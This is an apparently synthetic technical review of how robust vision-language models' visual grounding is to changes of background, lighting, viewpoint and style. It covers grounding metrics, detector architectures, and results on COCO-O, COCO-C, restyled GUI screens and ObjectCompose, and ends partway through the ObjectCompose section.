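# Robustness of visual grounding to changes of background, lighting, viewpoint and style in vision-language models

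## What visual grounding is and how its robustness is measured

Visual grounding is the task of finding the object or place in an image that a phrase describes. For example, if a person tells a kitchen robot to fetch "the red cup by the sink", a vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text) has to locate that cup in the picture from the robot's camera. A phrase meant to single out one object is called a referring expression. *Referring Expression Comprehension* (Qiao, Deng and Wu, 2020), an early survey of the field, distinguishes the task from ordinary object detection. A classic detector sorts objects into categories fixed in advance, whereas a grounding model receives the phrase only at test time. The hard part is telling the target from other objects of the same kind, such as other cups in the kitchen.

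Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the image changes but the phrase still describes the same object. This report considers changes of background, lighting, viewpoint and style, which affect the image in quite different ways.

New tiles and a new worktop change the background but leave the cup's pixels and correct position unchanged. The sink is also part of the background, but the phrase mentions it. If an image editor removes the sink, the cup is still there but the phrase is no longer true, so a drop in accuracy is partly due to the edit.

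Dimming the lights changes the brightness, contrast, shadows and colours in a scene but leaves the objects' positions and outlines the same. A red cup can look dark brown, and the word "red" then does little to help a model find it.

Moving the camera changes nearly everything in the image even though the room stays the same. The cup's position, size and visible side can all change, and the kettle may now hide half of it. Annotators must therefore mark the correct region again in the new image. The description may also stop being accurate, since a cup that is still "by the sink" may no longer appear "left of the sink".

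A change of style, such as a pencil sketch of the same kitchen, keeps the layout and rough outlines but removes texture and colour. Researchers rarely redraw the same scene and instead collect other drawings of similar objects, so the images differ in more than style.

### Outputs and scores

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) defines grounding broadly enough to cover questions and instructions as well as descriptions. The output is usually a box, a mask or a point. A box is a rectangle around the object, given by four numbers. A mask marks every pixel that belongs to the object. A point is a pair of coordinates, which may be enough for a gripper or a mouse click.

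The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU): the area that the predicted and the true box share, divided by the area the two cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. Take two square boxes 100 pixels wide, one of them shifted sideways by $d$ pixels. They share an area of $100(100-d)$ and together cover $100(100+d)$, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{100-d}{100+d}.$$

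If a predicted box is the same size as the cup's 100-by-100-pixel box but shifted 20 pixels sideways, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If it is also shifted 20 pixels down, the IoU drops to 0.47. A strict threshold of 0.95 allows a sideways shift of only about 2.5 pixels. The tolerance also shrinks with the object. If the camera backs away until the cup is 20 pixels wide, a threshold of 0.95 allows a shift of about half a pixel, and even 0.5 allows less than 7 pixels. A change of viewpoint can therefore lower the score even when the model's boxes are off by the same few pixels as before.

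The common summary metric for referring expressions is Acc@0.5, the share of phrases for which the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Our 100-pixel box could slide 33 pixels and still pass, so Acc@0.5 mostly measures whether the model picked the right object and is a poor measure of how tightly it drew the box.

Points need a different rule, under which an answer is correct if the point falls inside the object's mask. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (Yu, Poirson and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar, earlier test for people, in which workers read a phrase and clicked on the object they took it to mean. A phrase entered the dataset only if the click landed on the right object. The point-in-mask rule does not measure how well a model locates the object's extent. It also penalizes small errors on thin objects, since a point can miss the handle of a ladle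 by two pixels and fail where a box would have passed.

Detectors return many boxes, each with a confidence score, and the standard measure of their performance depends on how those scores rank the boxes. The boxes are sorted from most to least confident, and precision and recall are computed after each one. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) defines average precision (AP) as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes.

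A small case shows what this measures. There are two red cups, and the detector returns three boxes in the order right, wrong, right. Precision is 1 when the first cup turns up and 2/3 when the second does, which averages to 0.83. Now dim the light so that the wrong box moves to the top of the list. Precision at the two hits becomes 1/2 and 2/3, and the average falls to 0.58, although no box has moved. (Evaluation software usually smooths the curve first, which would make the second figure 0.67.)

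A stricter version of mAP averages the scores at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. An mAP figure is of little use for comparison unless its thresholds are stated. In 2024, Chhipa and colleagues listed the detector OWL-ViT at 42.9 on ordinary photographs with the single threshold of 0.5, and at 26.4 with all ten.

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, write their boxes out as text. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting waste, notes that these boxes have no confidence scores, so they can't be ranked to compute ordinary mAP. Models that produce masks are easier to evaluate. In *Pro-Bench*, Nwankwo, Alaran and colleagues (2026) scored boxes for every model, including those that could also draw masks, because boxes were the only output all the models could supply.

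The standard test of grounding is RefCOCO, along with the related RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. All three pair phrases with pictures from COCO, Microsoft's collection of ordinary web photographs. Yu and colleagues count 142,209 phrases for 50,000 objects in RefCOCO. The phrases come from a two-player game in which one player described an outlined object and the other had to click on it. RefCOCO+ excludes location words, and RefCOCOg has longer phrases, averaging 8.4 words compared with 3.6 in RefCOCO.

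A test with longer phrases does not necessarily require a model to understand them. Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, shuffled the words of each RefCOCOg test phrase and asked five people to choose the target from boxes already drawn on the image. At least three of the five chose correctly for 83.7% of the items. Word order can change which object a phrase refers to, as in "the sink by the red cup" and "the red cup by the sink", but most test items do not depend on it. ViLBERT, the best of the four models tested, scored 85.9% on the items that people could solve from shuffled words and 72.0% on the rest. People given the phrases in their proper order scored 98% and 95% on samples of the same two groups. A drop in accuracy on darkened RefCOCOg photographs would therefore mainly reflect difficulty recognising objects in the dark, rather than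 difficulty understanding the relations between them.

### Five designs and where a change could enter

Models locate objects in quite different ways, and each method suggests a point at which a visual change might cause errors. These suggestions are hypotheses based on the models' architectures and need experimental support. The first three models are open-vocabulary detectors, which draw boxes around whatever a text prompt names and give each box a score.

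OWL-ViT, from Google Research, has the simplest design. Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, started with a network that cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and lets the tokens exchange information over many layers. They first trained it alongside a text encoder on 3.6 billion image-text pairs, so that matching images and texts ended up close in one vector space. Then they removed the layer that pools all tokens into one and attached two small output heads to every token. One head predicts a box as an offset from a default position centred on the token's patch. The other produces a vector that describes the box's content. A 768-pixel-square image with 32-pixel patches yields 576 candidate boxes.

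The text encoder processes the phrase separately and turns it into a single vector. The model compares this vector with those of the candidates only in the last layer, after all the boxes are in place, and returns the best match. Minderer and colleagues wanted this design for speed, because it let them run thousands of phrases against one image without processing the image again.

The likely weak point is the cup's content vector. Because tokens exchange information, this vector also picks up some information about the tiles and the worktop. A new background or a drawing style could therefore move it away from the vector for "red cup" even if the box stays accurate, and the phrase can't correct for this shift. OWLv2, the 2023 successor, keeps the layout and adds self-training, in which an existing detector draws boxes on many web images and the new model learns from them. If OWLv2 is more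 robust than OWL-ViT, the first explanation to test is its wider range of training images.

Grounding DINO brings the text in early and keeps on bringing it in. As Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, describe it, one network extracts image features and another extracts word features. Six layers then mix the two in both directions, so that image tokens draw on the words and words draw on the image. Next comes a selection. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the vector of image token $i$ and $\mathbf{t}_j$ for the vector of text token $j$ (a word or part of one), each image token gets the score

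$$s_i = \max_j \; \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{t}_j,$$

and the 900 highest-scoring tokens, out of more than 10,000, go forward as candidates. Six decoder layers refine their boxes, consulting both image and text at each layer. For a referring expression, the box with the highest final score is the answer.

Because the formula takes a maximum over words, an image token that matches only "sink" is selected as easily as one that matches "cup", and the decoder has to identify the object that the whole phrase describes. Early mixing might help with a change of style, because the word "cup" can strengthen cup-like features in a pencil drawing. It might equally hurt when the new background is full of red things, because the word "red" would strengthen their features too, and they would compete for the 900 places. The architecture alone does not determine which effect is larger.

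YOLO-World comes from a family of fast detectors that predict all their boxes in a single pass through a convolutional network. The network slides small filters across the image, so each value in the early layers depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Later layers combine these values into coarser maps, where each value covers a wider area. Chhipa and colleagues describe two additions that make YOLO-World open-vocabulary. A module called RepVL-PAN aligns text vectors with image features where the network merges its fine and coarse maps, and a contrastive training objective pulls the vector of an image region towards matching text and away from other text.

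Convolutional networks may be vulnerable to changes in fine detail. Sensor noise in a dim kitchen, motion blur and the blank surfaces of a line drawing all disrupt the small neighbourhoods of pixels that the first layers depend on, and later layers cannot restore the lost information. New tiles some distance from the cup should matter less than in OWL-ViT, where any token can use information from any other. This second guess is less certain, because the deep layers of a convolutional network also cover large areas.

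SAM 3, from Meta, is a segmenter: it returns a mask for every object that matches a short noun phrase. "Red cup" is a proper prompt for it and "the red cup by the sink" strictly is not. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, say that they did not design it for long referring expressions, and they pair it with a multimodal language model for those. Inside, the image features first take in the prompt, and then a set of candidate queries each propose a box, a mask and a score for how well the object matches. The unusual part is a separate presence token, which estimates from the whole image whether the named thing is there at all. The final score of candidate $i$ is a product:

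$$\text{score}_i = p(\text{present}) \times p(i \text{ matches} \mid \text{present}).$$

A background change can therefore make the model miss an object by lowering the presence estimate alone. If a cup's own score is 0.9 and the presence estimate is 0.95, the final score is 0.86. If the same cup appears in a forest and the presence estimate falls to 0.4, the final score is 0.36. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model then returns nothing, although the cup's own score has not changed. Whether this loss shows up in the results depends on the metric. The presence estimate multiplies every candidate in the image equally, so their order stays the same, and a test that takes the top box regardless of its score would show no loss. mAP would show a loss because it ranks boxes from many images together.

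Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model from Alibaba, has no list of candidates. According to the Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, a vision encoder turns the image into features and a small network merges each two-by-two block of them into one visual token. The language model reads these tokens together with the instruction. It then writes the box or point as numbers on a scale from 0 to 1000, so an edge halfway across the picture is at 500 whatever the resolution. Each digit depends on the ones already written. (Some other models, as Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit explain, divide the image into fixed bins and output a special token for each bin instead of digits.)

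A visual change can affect grounding through the encoder in any of the designs. It could also do so through the language model's expectations. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research in which vision-language models relied less on the image and more on what text usually says as their output grew longer. In a dark kitchen, such a model might wrongly draw a neat box where cups often stand, with no low confidence score to reveal the error.

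Qwen3-VL's training data complicate any comparison. They include all three RefCOCO datasets, so its ordinary scores on those datasets come from data of a kind it has already seen. They also include boxes that Grounding DINO helped to draw on unlabelled images. If the two models fail on the same pictures, shared data may be the reason, even if their designs differ.

### Drop, retention and effective robustness

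Robustness can be measured by comparing a model's score on ordinary images with its score on images that differ in background, lighting, viewpoint or style. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, meaning a systematic difference between the training images and the test images. The absolute drop is the score on ordinary images minus the score on shifted images, and retention is the score on shifted images divided by the score on ordinary images. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the relative drop, which is one minus retention. On its set of drawings, handicrafts and bad-weather photographs, the relative drop for Faster R-CNN, an older detector, was 55.7%, so its retention was 44.3%.

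Both measures depend on the starting point. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one classifier that goes from 0.80 to 0.75 and another that goes from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is still ahead on the shifted images, but it was so far ahead on the ordinary ones that one would have expected more of it. They plotted 78 standard classifiers by their two accuracies and found that the ordinary accuracy predicted the shifted one very closely. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above that trend:

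$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. Mao and colleagues carried the idea over to detectors, with mAP in place of accuracy and a straight line for $\beta$, whose slope of 0.45 they fitted to eleven classic detectors.

Two invented detectors, scored in mAP, show how the measures can disagree.

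| Model | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Absolute drop | Retention | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70% | +7.5 |
| B | 60 | 39 | 21 | 65% | +12 |

A is more robust by absolute drop and by retention, but B is more robust by effective robustness. The rankings differ because, with a straight line through zero, effective robustness equals the ordinary score times the amount by which retention exceeds 0.45. That is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 for A and 60 × 0.20 = 12 for B, so a strong model gets more credit for the same retention. If A instead scored 12 on ordinary images and 6 on shifted ones, its absolute drop would shrink to 6, far below B's 21, even though its retention would fall to 50%. This is called a floor effect, where the drop is small because the model was already failing on ordinary images.

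None of the three replaces the plain score on shifted images. The owner of the kitchen robot would choose B because it does better in both conditions. Another weakness of effective robustness is that the trend line depends on the models used to fit it. Detectors trained on COCO photographs have an advantage on ordinary COCO images, and an open-vocabulary detector without that training can land above the line only because it lacks this advantage. Taori and colleagues also warn that a training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images.

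All of these figures come from comparing two sets of images, which may differ in more than the intended change. For example, the shifted images might have smaller cups, or more of them. A paired test avoids this by using the same scene and phrase with and without the change.

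## Drawings, paintings and degraded images: three open-vocabulary detectors

Most measurements of how detectors cope with a change of style use COCO-O, a test set that Mao and colleagues published in 2023. Scores on COCO's ordinary photographs had been rising for years, and the researchers wanted to know whether detectors had really improved or had only come to fit those photographs. They therefore collected pictures in which objects from COCO's 80 classes look different.

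They searched the web for a style together with an object, such as "cartoon + dog". Most results showed a single large dog in the middle of the picture, which is easy to locate, so they added more objects to the search ("cartoon + dog + car"). For rare combinations such as "fog + bowl + tv", they tried several search engines. The set has 6,782 images and 26,624 labelled boxes: 961 photographs of scenes in rain, snow or fog, 954 paintings, 961 images of handmade things such as origami and toys, 1,996 cartoons, 918 tattoos and 992 sketches. These are listed from most visual detail to least, starting with photographs in which a car keeps its colour and texture and ending with sketches in which it is only lines.

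The weather images are ordinary photographs, so an average over all six groups mixes changes of style with a change of weather. The groups also differ in crowding, with about five labelled objects per painting and fewer than two per tattoo image. COCO-O has about 5% more single-object images than COCO, but when Mao and colleagues deleted some of these at random, the scores hardly changed. However, they did not match object sizes, and COCO-O has no photograph of the same scene to compare with each drawing.

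They then tested more than 100 detectors. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of a detector that turns the image into features) fell from 37.4 mAP on COCO to 16.4 on COCO-O. (All mAP figures here average over the ten IoU thresholds unless another threshold is given.) A newer backbone, PVTv2-B2, raised the COCO-O score to 24.9 and effective robustness from −0.4 to +4.3. Redesigning the later stages, which merge the features and draw the boxes, never brought effective robustness above +0.6. Training on photographs repainted in other styles helped more, raising the original Faster R-CNN from 16.4 to 20.4 on COCO-O while lowering its COCO score by 0.7 points.

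Detection transformers did worst. They start from a set of learned queries, each of which yields at most one object, so they need neither predefined candidate boxes nor a step that removes duplicates. The original, DETR, fell from 42.0 to 17.1, and Deformable DETR fell from 44.5 to 18.5, which put both below the trend line. Mao and colleagues suspected that learned queries depend more on the training photographs than hand-designed candidate boxes do, but they did not determine the cause.

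Their table of stronger models is evidence against a general weakness in detection transformers. DINO, the detection transformer that Grounding DINO extends, went from 58.5 to 42.1 with a large Swin-L backbone and extra training data, an effective robustness of +15.8. DyHead, which is not a detection transformer, went from 56.2 to 35.3 (+10.0), also with a Swin-L backbone and extra data. *LLMDet* (2025), which introduces an open-vocabulary detector of that name, reports only +0.5 for DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone. The poor results of 2023 are therefore probably due more to small backbones and little training data than to the transformer design.

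The highest COCO-O score in 2023 was 57.8, from EVA, a model with about a billion parameters. GLIP-L, which takes a text prompt, ranked 25th of 53 strong detectors on COCO (51.4) but third on COCO-O (48.0). Mao and colleagues warned that such models may do well because their huge training sets already contain drawings. That would not matter to a user who only wants cartoons labelled, but it would make the score weaker evidence that a model can handle styles absent from its training data.

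### The 2024 comparison

In 2024 Chhipa and colleagues ran OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO on COCO-O without further training. The text prompt for each image listed only the classes present in that image. The models therefore did the simplest kind of grounding, locating objects from plain class names.

| Detector | COCO | Weather | Painting | Handmade | Cartoon | Tattoo | Sketch | COCO-O average |
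|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 26.4 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 12.3 | 17.2 | 7.7 | 14.6 | 16.0 |
| YOLO-World | 39.3 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 23.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 48.4 | 33.7 | 42.3 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 44.9 | 41.5 |

On average, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World kept about 60% of their COCO scores, and Grounding DINO kept 86%. Effective robustness, with the same slope of 0.45, is 4.1 for OWL-ViT, 5.7 for YOLO-World and 19.7 for Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO is far ahead on all of these measures, and Chhipa and colleagues concluded that it was the most robust of the three.

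The averages hide large differences between types of image. YOLO-World kept 96% of its COCO score in bad weather and 92% on paintings, but only 38% on sketches and 26% on tattoos. It led OWL-ViT by 13 points on photographs but by only 0.4 on sketches.

The loss also depends on the IoU threshold. At the single threshold of 0.5, OWL-ViT fell from 42.9 to 22.1 (52% retention) and YOLO-World from 51.2 to 28.2 (55%). Oddly, the looser threshold gives the bigger loss, probably because the objects in drawings are larger, which makes the strict thresholds easier to pass and raises the ten-threshold score on COCO-O.

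### Rankings that cross as the damage grows

The same study used COCO-C, a test set from 2019 that leaves the content of the pictures alone and damages the files. It applies fifteen corruptions to ordinary COCO photographs, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five severities. The annotators' boxes stay valid, and every damaged photograph has an undamaged twin, so COCO-C is a paired test. (A few corruptions do shift pixels. Zoom blur, for example, averages several enlarged copies of the photograph, which smears the edges outwards.)

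| Corruption | Detector | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | OWL-ViT | 22.4 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| | YOLO-World | 28.2 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| | Grounding DINO | 21.8 | 19.3 | 19.4 | 17.7 | 12.7 |
| JPEG compression | OWL-ViT | 27.3 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 21.4 | 13.0 |
| | YOLO-World | 24.9 | 15.2 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| | Grounding DINO | 24.3 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
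| Brightness | OWL-ViT | 23.3 | 22.4 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 17.9 |
| | YOLO-World | 33.5 | 27.0 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| | Grounding DINO | 26.1 | 26.1 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 24.9 |

Under Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, YOLO-World scores highest of the three detectors at severity 1 and lowest at severity 5. JPEG compression hardly affects OWL-ViT until severity 4. OWL-ViT scores 26.5 at severity 3, more than twice YOLO-World's score, and Grounding DINO overtakes it only at severity 5.

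At severity 1, YOLO-World leads in twelve of the fifteen corruptions, OWL-ViT in two and Grounding DINO in one. At severity 5, Grounding DINO leads in all fifteen. Between these two severities, the average over the corruptions falls from 26.7 to 6.3 for YOLO-World, from 22.5 to 14.1 for Grounding DINO and from 20.3 to 8.1 for OWL-ViT. In the tables of Chhipa and colleagues, Grounding DINO already has the highest average at severity 2, although their discussion puts YOLO-World in front at every severity. One would pick YOLO-World for a camera with slightly grainy pictures and Grounding DINO for a very noisy one, a difference that a test at a single severity would have missed.

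Some of YOLO-World's early lead may be an artefact. Its score drops by 6.5 points when the brightness corruption goes from severity 1 to 2, but the next three steps lower it by only 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Fog and contrast produce the same early drop in YOLO-World but not in the other two detectors. The paper's description of its experiments mentions only severity 1, although the tables cover all five levels, so the results for the harder levels may come from a separate run with different settings. YOLO-World's fall from first to last under Gaussian noise does not depend on the severity 1 results, because it still leads at severity 2 and is last at severity 5.

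YOLO-World's losses partly fit the guess that a convolutional network depends on fine detail in small neighbourhoods of pixels. Pixelation, which replaces small blocks of the image with single colours, cuts its score from 23.4 to 0.6, and OWL-ViT's from 24.8 to 8.5. Strong noise and heavy compression also cause some of YOLO-World's largest losses, while paintings and brightness changes hurt it much less. But OWL-ViT, which isn't convolutional, also did badly on sketches and tattoos. The three detectors were also trained on different images, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

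### Is Grounding DINO the most robust?

The weak point in the case for Grounding DINO is its starting score of 48.4 on COCO. Chhipa and colleagues took this figure from Liu and colleagues, who obtained it with a small Swin-T backbone, rather than measuring it themselves. Their own COCO-C results do not fit it. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, Grounding DINO's highest score is 26.1, under the mildest change of brightness. This would mean that a barely visible edit reduced its score by 46%, yet the far stronger change at severity 5 lowers it by only another 1.2 points. A detector that sensitive to brightness would lose much more accuracy as the change grew.

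It is also hard to believe that one detector, run with the same settings, would score 41.1 on tattoos and 26.1 on slightly brightened photographs, so the settings must have differed. Discarding low-scoring boxes or using smaller input images would lower mAP, but the published numbers are not enough to identify the cause. OWL-ViT has a similar but smaller oddity, scoring higher under mild JPEG compression (27.3) than on undamaged photographs (26.4). In the study's separate test of replaced backgrounds, Grounding DINO came last of the three on the unedited photographs.

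The prompts also make the 86% retention figure too high. A detector given all 80 class names may label a cartoon dog a cat or a teddy bear, but one given only the word "dog" just has to find whatever looks most like a dog. This help is probably worth more on drawings than on photographs, because classes are harder to tell apart in drawings. The detector had this help on the drawings, but its 48.4 on photographs comes from the standard COCO benchmark, in which all 80 classes are possible answers.

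YOLO-World and Grounding DINO also differ in which styles are hardest for them. Mao and colleagues found sketches and tattoos the hardest and weather among the easiest, and YOLO-World roughly follows that pattern. Grounding DINO almost reverses it, doing best on cartoons, second best on sketches and worst on weather. It is strange that a detector would find a car more easily in a line drawing than in a photograph with snow.

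In a separate test reported in *LLMDet*, Grounding DINO with the same small backbone scores 48.4 on COCO and 37.6 on COCO-O. These scores give a retention of 78% instead of 86%, and an effective robustness of +15.8 instead of +19.7.

Grounding DINO still leads on drawings, since even 37.6 is well above YOLO-World's 23.4 and OWL-ViT's 16.0, although those two had the easier prompts. The finding that it declines more slowly under heavy corruption also still holds, because it relies only on Grounding DINO's scores on corrupted images, not its clean score. The results don't support an exact retention figure or any claim about how much mild corruption lowers its score. Grounding DINO is also the most robust only among these three detectors, since GLIP-L had reached 48.0 on COCO-O a year earlier with a larger backbone and more data.

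*LLMDet* also includes a better-matched comparison of designs. GLIP's small version has the same Swin-T backbone as Grounding DINO and the same three sources of training data. It scores 46.1 on COCO, only 2.3 points below Grounding DINO, but 29.0 on COCO-O, 8.6 points below, so something in Grounding DINO's design or training procedure appears to help with changes of style. Grounding DINO is a detection transformer, so this is further evidence against the general weakness of such detectors that Mao and colleagues reported.

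Data matter too. MM-Grounding-DINO, an open version of the same design with a different training mix, scores higher on COCO (50.4) and lower on COCO-O (34.0). The LLMDet detector itself started from MM-Grounding-DINO and trained further on images with detailed captions. This took it to 55.6 on COCO and 36.1 on COCO-O, and the paper describes it as more robust to changes of domain. Its score on drawings did rise, but retention fell from 67% to 65% and effective robustness from 11.3 to 11.1. (The extra training also included COCO images, which favours the ordinary score.)

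### Style robustness in 2025 and 2026

By August 2025 the best detectors lost almost no accuracy on COCO-O. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter image encoder from Meta, which is a different model from the detector DINO. The encoder was trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. The researchers then froze it and trained only a small detection transformer on top.

| Detector | Year of test | Text prompt | COCO | COCO-O | Retention |
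|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 2023 | no | 37.4 | 16.4 | 44% |
| EVA | 2023 | no | 64.2 | 57.8 | 90% |
| GLIP-L | 2023 | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | 93% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2025 | yes | 48.4 | 37.6 | 78% |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 2025 | no | 65.4 | 63.7 | 97% |
| PEspatial with DETA | 2025 | no | 65.3 | 64.0 | 98% |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 2025 | no | 65.6 | 66.4 | 101% |

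The last three are all detection transformers with a fixed set of classes, trained on COCO's 80. They take no phrase as input, so their scores are evidence about recognising drawn objects and only indirectly about grounding. A retention of 101% means that COCO-O can no longer show much difference between the largest models. It doesn't mean that drawings are easier than photographs, because the two scores come from different pictures, and those in COCO-O may have larger or fewer objects.

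In August 2026, *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) raised the record on COCO-O from 66.3 to 66.5 by passing each image through a few of DINOv3's middle layers again before making a prediction. This roughly doubled the running time. Even without this step, the detector needs 2.7 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, which is slow for a robot.

The same DINOv3 detector scores 54.9 on COCO-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities, which is about 16% below its score on undamaged photographs. In 2023, Faster R-CNN's score fell by 50% on COCO-C and 56% on COCO-O. Drawings used to be the harder of the two tests, but they are no longer a problem for the strongest detector, while noise and blur still are. A very large training set can contain many drawings of dogs, but severe blur permanently removes some of the information in a photograph. When Chen and colleagues used DINOv3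 to label every pixel of indoor and outdoor scenes, the accuracy was 62.6 on clean images, 61.6 under changed brightness and 42.4 under zoom blur.

Smaller detectors are still less robust than larger ones. *ContextShift* (2026) reports that its modern detectors lose between 49.6% and 50.8% of their mAP from COCO to COCO-O. The same detectors differed much more when the experimenters changed the context around the objects, with missed objects per image rising by 23.5% to 71.8%, depending on the detector.

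*Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) tested a training method meant to keep an object's features stable across backgrounds in open-vocabulary detectors that take longer descriptions. The method raised scores on corrupted images, but corruption still reduced scores by about the same proportion.

### Restyled computer screens

None of these COCO-O scores comes from a multimodal language model, and mAP is a poor metric for such models. Computer screens are a cleaner way to test how they handle restyling. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the point to click, and a program can change a web page's appearance while keeping track of the target.

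In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) altered the web pages for 390 steps from recorded web tasks. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier relative of Qwen3-VL, and two descendants of Qwen2.5-VL with extra training on screens, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1. One version of each page had a new visual theme and shuffled elements, one was zoomed out to 70%, and one had smaller text. Each instruction had a direct form, which named the target ("click the Submit button"), and a relational form, which gave its position ("click the button above Email"). The models answered each form with and without first writing out their reasoning, which makes 4,680 comparisons for each kind of change.

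Restyling changed whether the answer was right in 698 cases, or 14.9%. Average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points because 378 answers went from right to wrong and 320 went from wrong to right. Zooming out changed slightly more answers, 726, but twice as many became wrong as became right, so average accuracy fell by 5.2 points. Average accuracy therefore understates how often restyling affects the models' answers.

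Some of that instability may come from the instructions. The program picks the landmark for a relational instruction after shuffling the page, so the instruction's wording can change along with the page's look. For direct instructions, which keep their wording, restyling changed 8.7% to 11.2% of answers, depending on the model. Smaller text, the mildest change, altered 4.2% to 7.8%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss from zooming to memorised positions, and they did find clicks where the target had been at full size. Smaller targets probably contribute too, since a button at 70% zoom has half its former area and is easier to miss. Both effects are small compared with that of the instruction's wording. On unchanged pages, relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27 points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5.

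Training on restyled pages did not fix the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in UI-TARS-1.5 on 6,500 altered screenshots, accuracy fell slightly on average. It fell further with about 25,000. Mao and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained Faster R-CNN on repainted photographs, though updating as few weights as Wang and colleagues did is a much weaker form of training.

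Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) found that GUI grounding models such as UGround were highly sensitive to low-resolution screenshots (*On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*).

Larger and newer models also struggle when the interface changes, but the evidence covers whole tasks, not grounding alone. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven computer-using agents, six with GPT-5.5 and one with Claude Opus 4.8, on clean and disturbed versions of web and phone tasks. The disturbances included larger fonts and rotated screens, but also pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three tries fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% relative to the clean version. These figures do not show whether an agent failed because it clicked the wrong place, acted before the page had loaded, or relied on a misleading label.

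## Replaced backgrounds: the ObjectCompose test

Replacing only the background is a narrower test than using a drawing, which changes both the object and its surroundings. The object's pixels and correct box stay the same, but accuracy can still fall because objects in training photographs tend to appear in typical places. For example, cups often appear in kitchens, so a model can learn to treat a kitchen as evidence for a cup.

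In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) measured how much evidence of this kind a background holds. They blanked out the main object in 5,505 photographs covering 582 classes and had models name the class from what was left. Versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with texts, were right 20% of the time on average, and versions of DINOv2, the predecessor of the DINOv3 encoder, were right 39% of the time. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The shape of the hole also provides some information about the class, but CLIP was right only 6% of the time when the rest of the picture was a plain colour, so most of the help came from the scene.

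Models rely on the scene most when the object is hard to see. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked six multimodal models to name the object inside a box marked on a photograph. In ordinary scenes, the models were correct about 80% of the time, and about 50% of the time when noise covered the object. When an image editor had replaced the object with a different one, accuracy was 40% to 50% without noise and close to zero with it. The models were probably guessing the object usually found in that scene. For objects that did not belong in the scene, adding noise to the surroundings instead made the models more accurate, and more noise helped more.

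### What a new background can do

If an editor moves the red cup from its kitchen to a snowy field, the surroundings no longer help the model recognise it as a cup. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that multimodal models are much worse at recognising objects when the things that usually accompany them are missing.

A new background can also lower the contrast at the object's edge. A red cup in front of a red curtain is hard to outline, and the model may draw its box too large or too small even if it has found the cup.

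Finally, the new scene may contain other objects that fully or partly match the phrase. A second red cup makes "the red cup" ambiguous, and even a red kettle may lead the model to box the wrong object. *FORUM* (2026) describes a referring-expression test called Ref-Adv, which uses hard distractors from the target's own category. *FORUM* tries to make multimodal models correct one another on such images, on the grounds that different model families tend to pick wrong objects in different places.

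These effects can move a model's score in opposite directions. A plain grey backdrop removes the kitchen cue, but it also removes every competitor and may make the edge of the cup clearer. A single score on new backgrounds combines all three effects, so a model whose score does not change may still depend heavily on context.

### How ObjectCompose repaints a photograph

ObjectCompose starts by separating the object from its surroundings. SAM, an earlier version of Meta's SAM 3, takes the photograph and the object's class name and returns a mask. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the whole scene in a sentence. ObjectCompose then gives the mask, the photograph and a text prompt to a version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting (filling in part of a picture). This model keeps what is inside the mask and repaints everything else.

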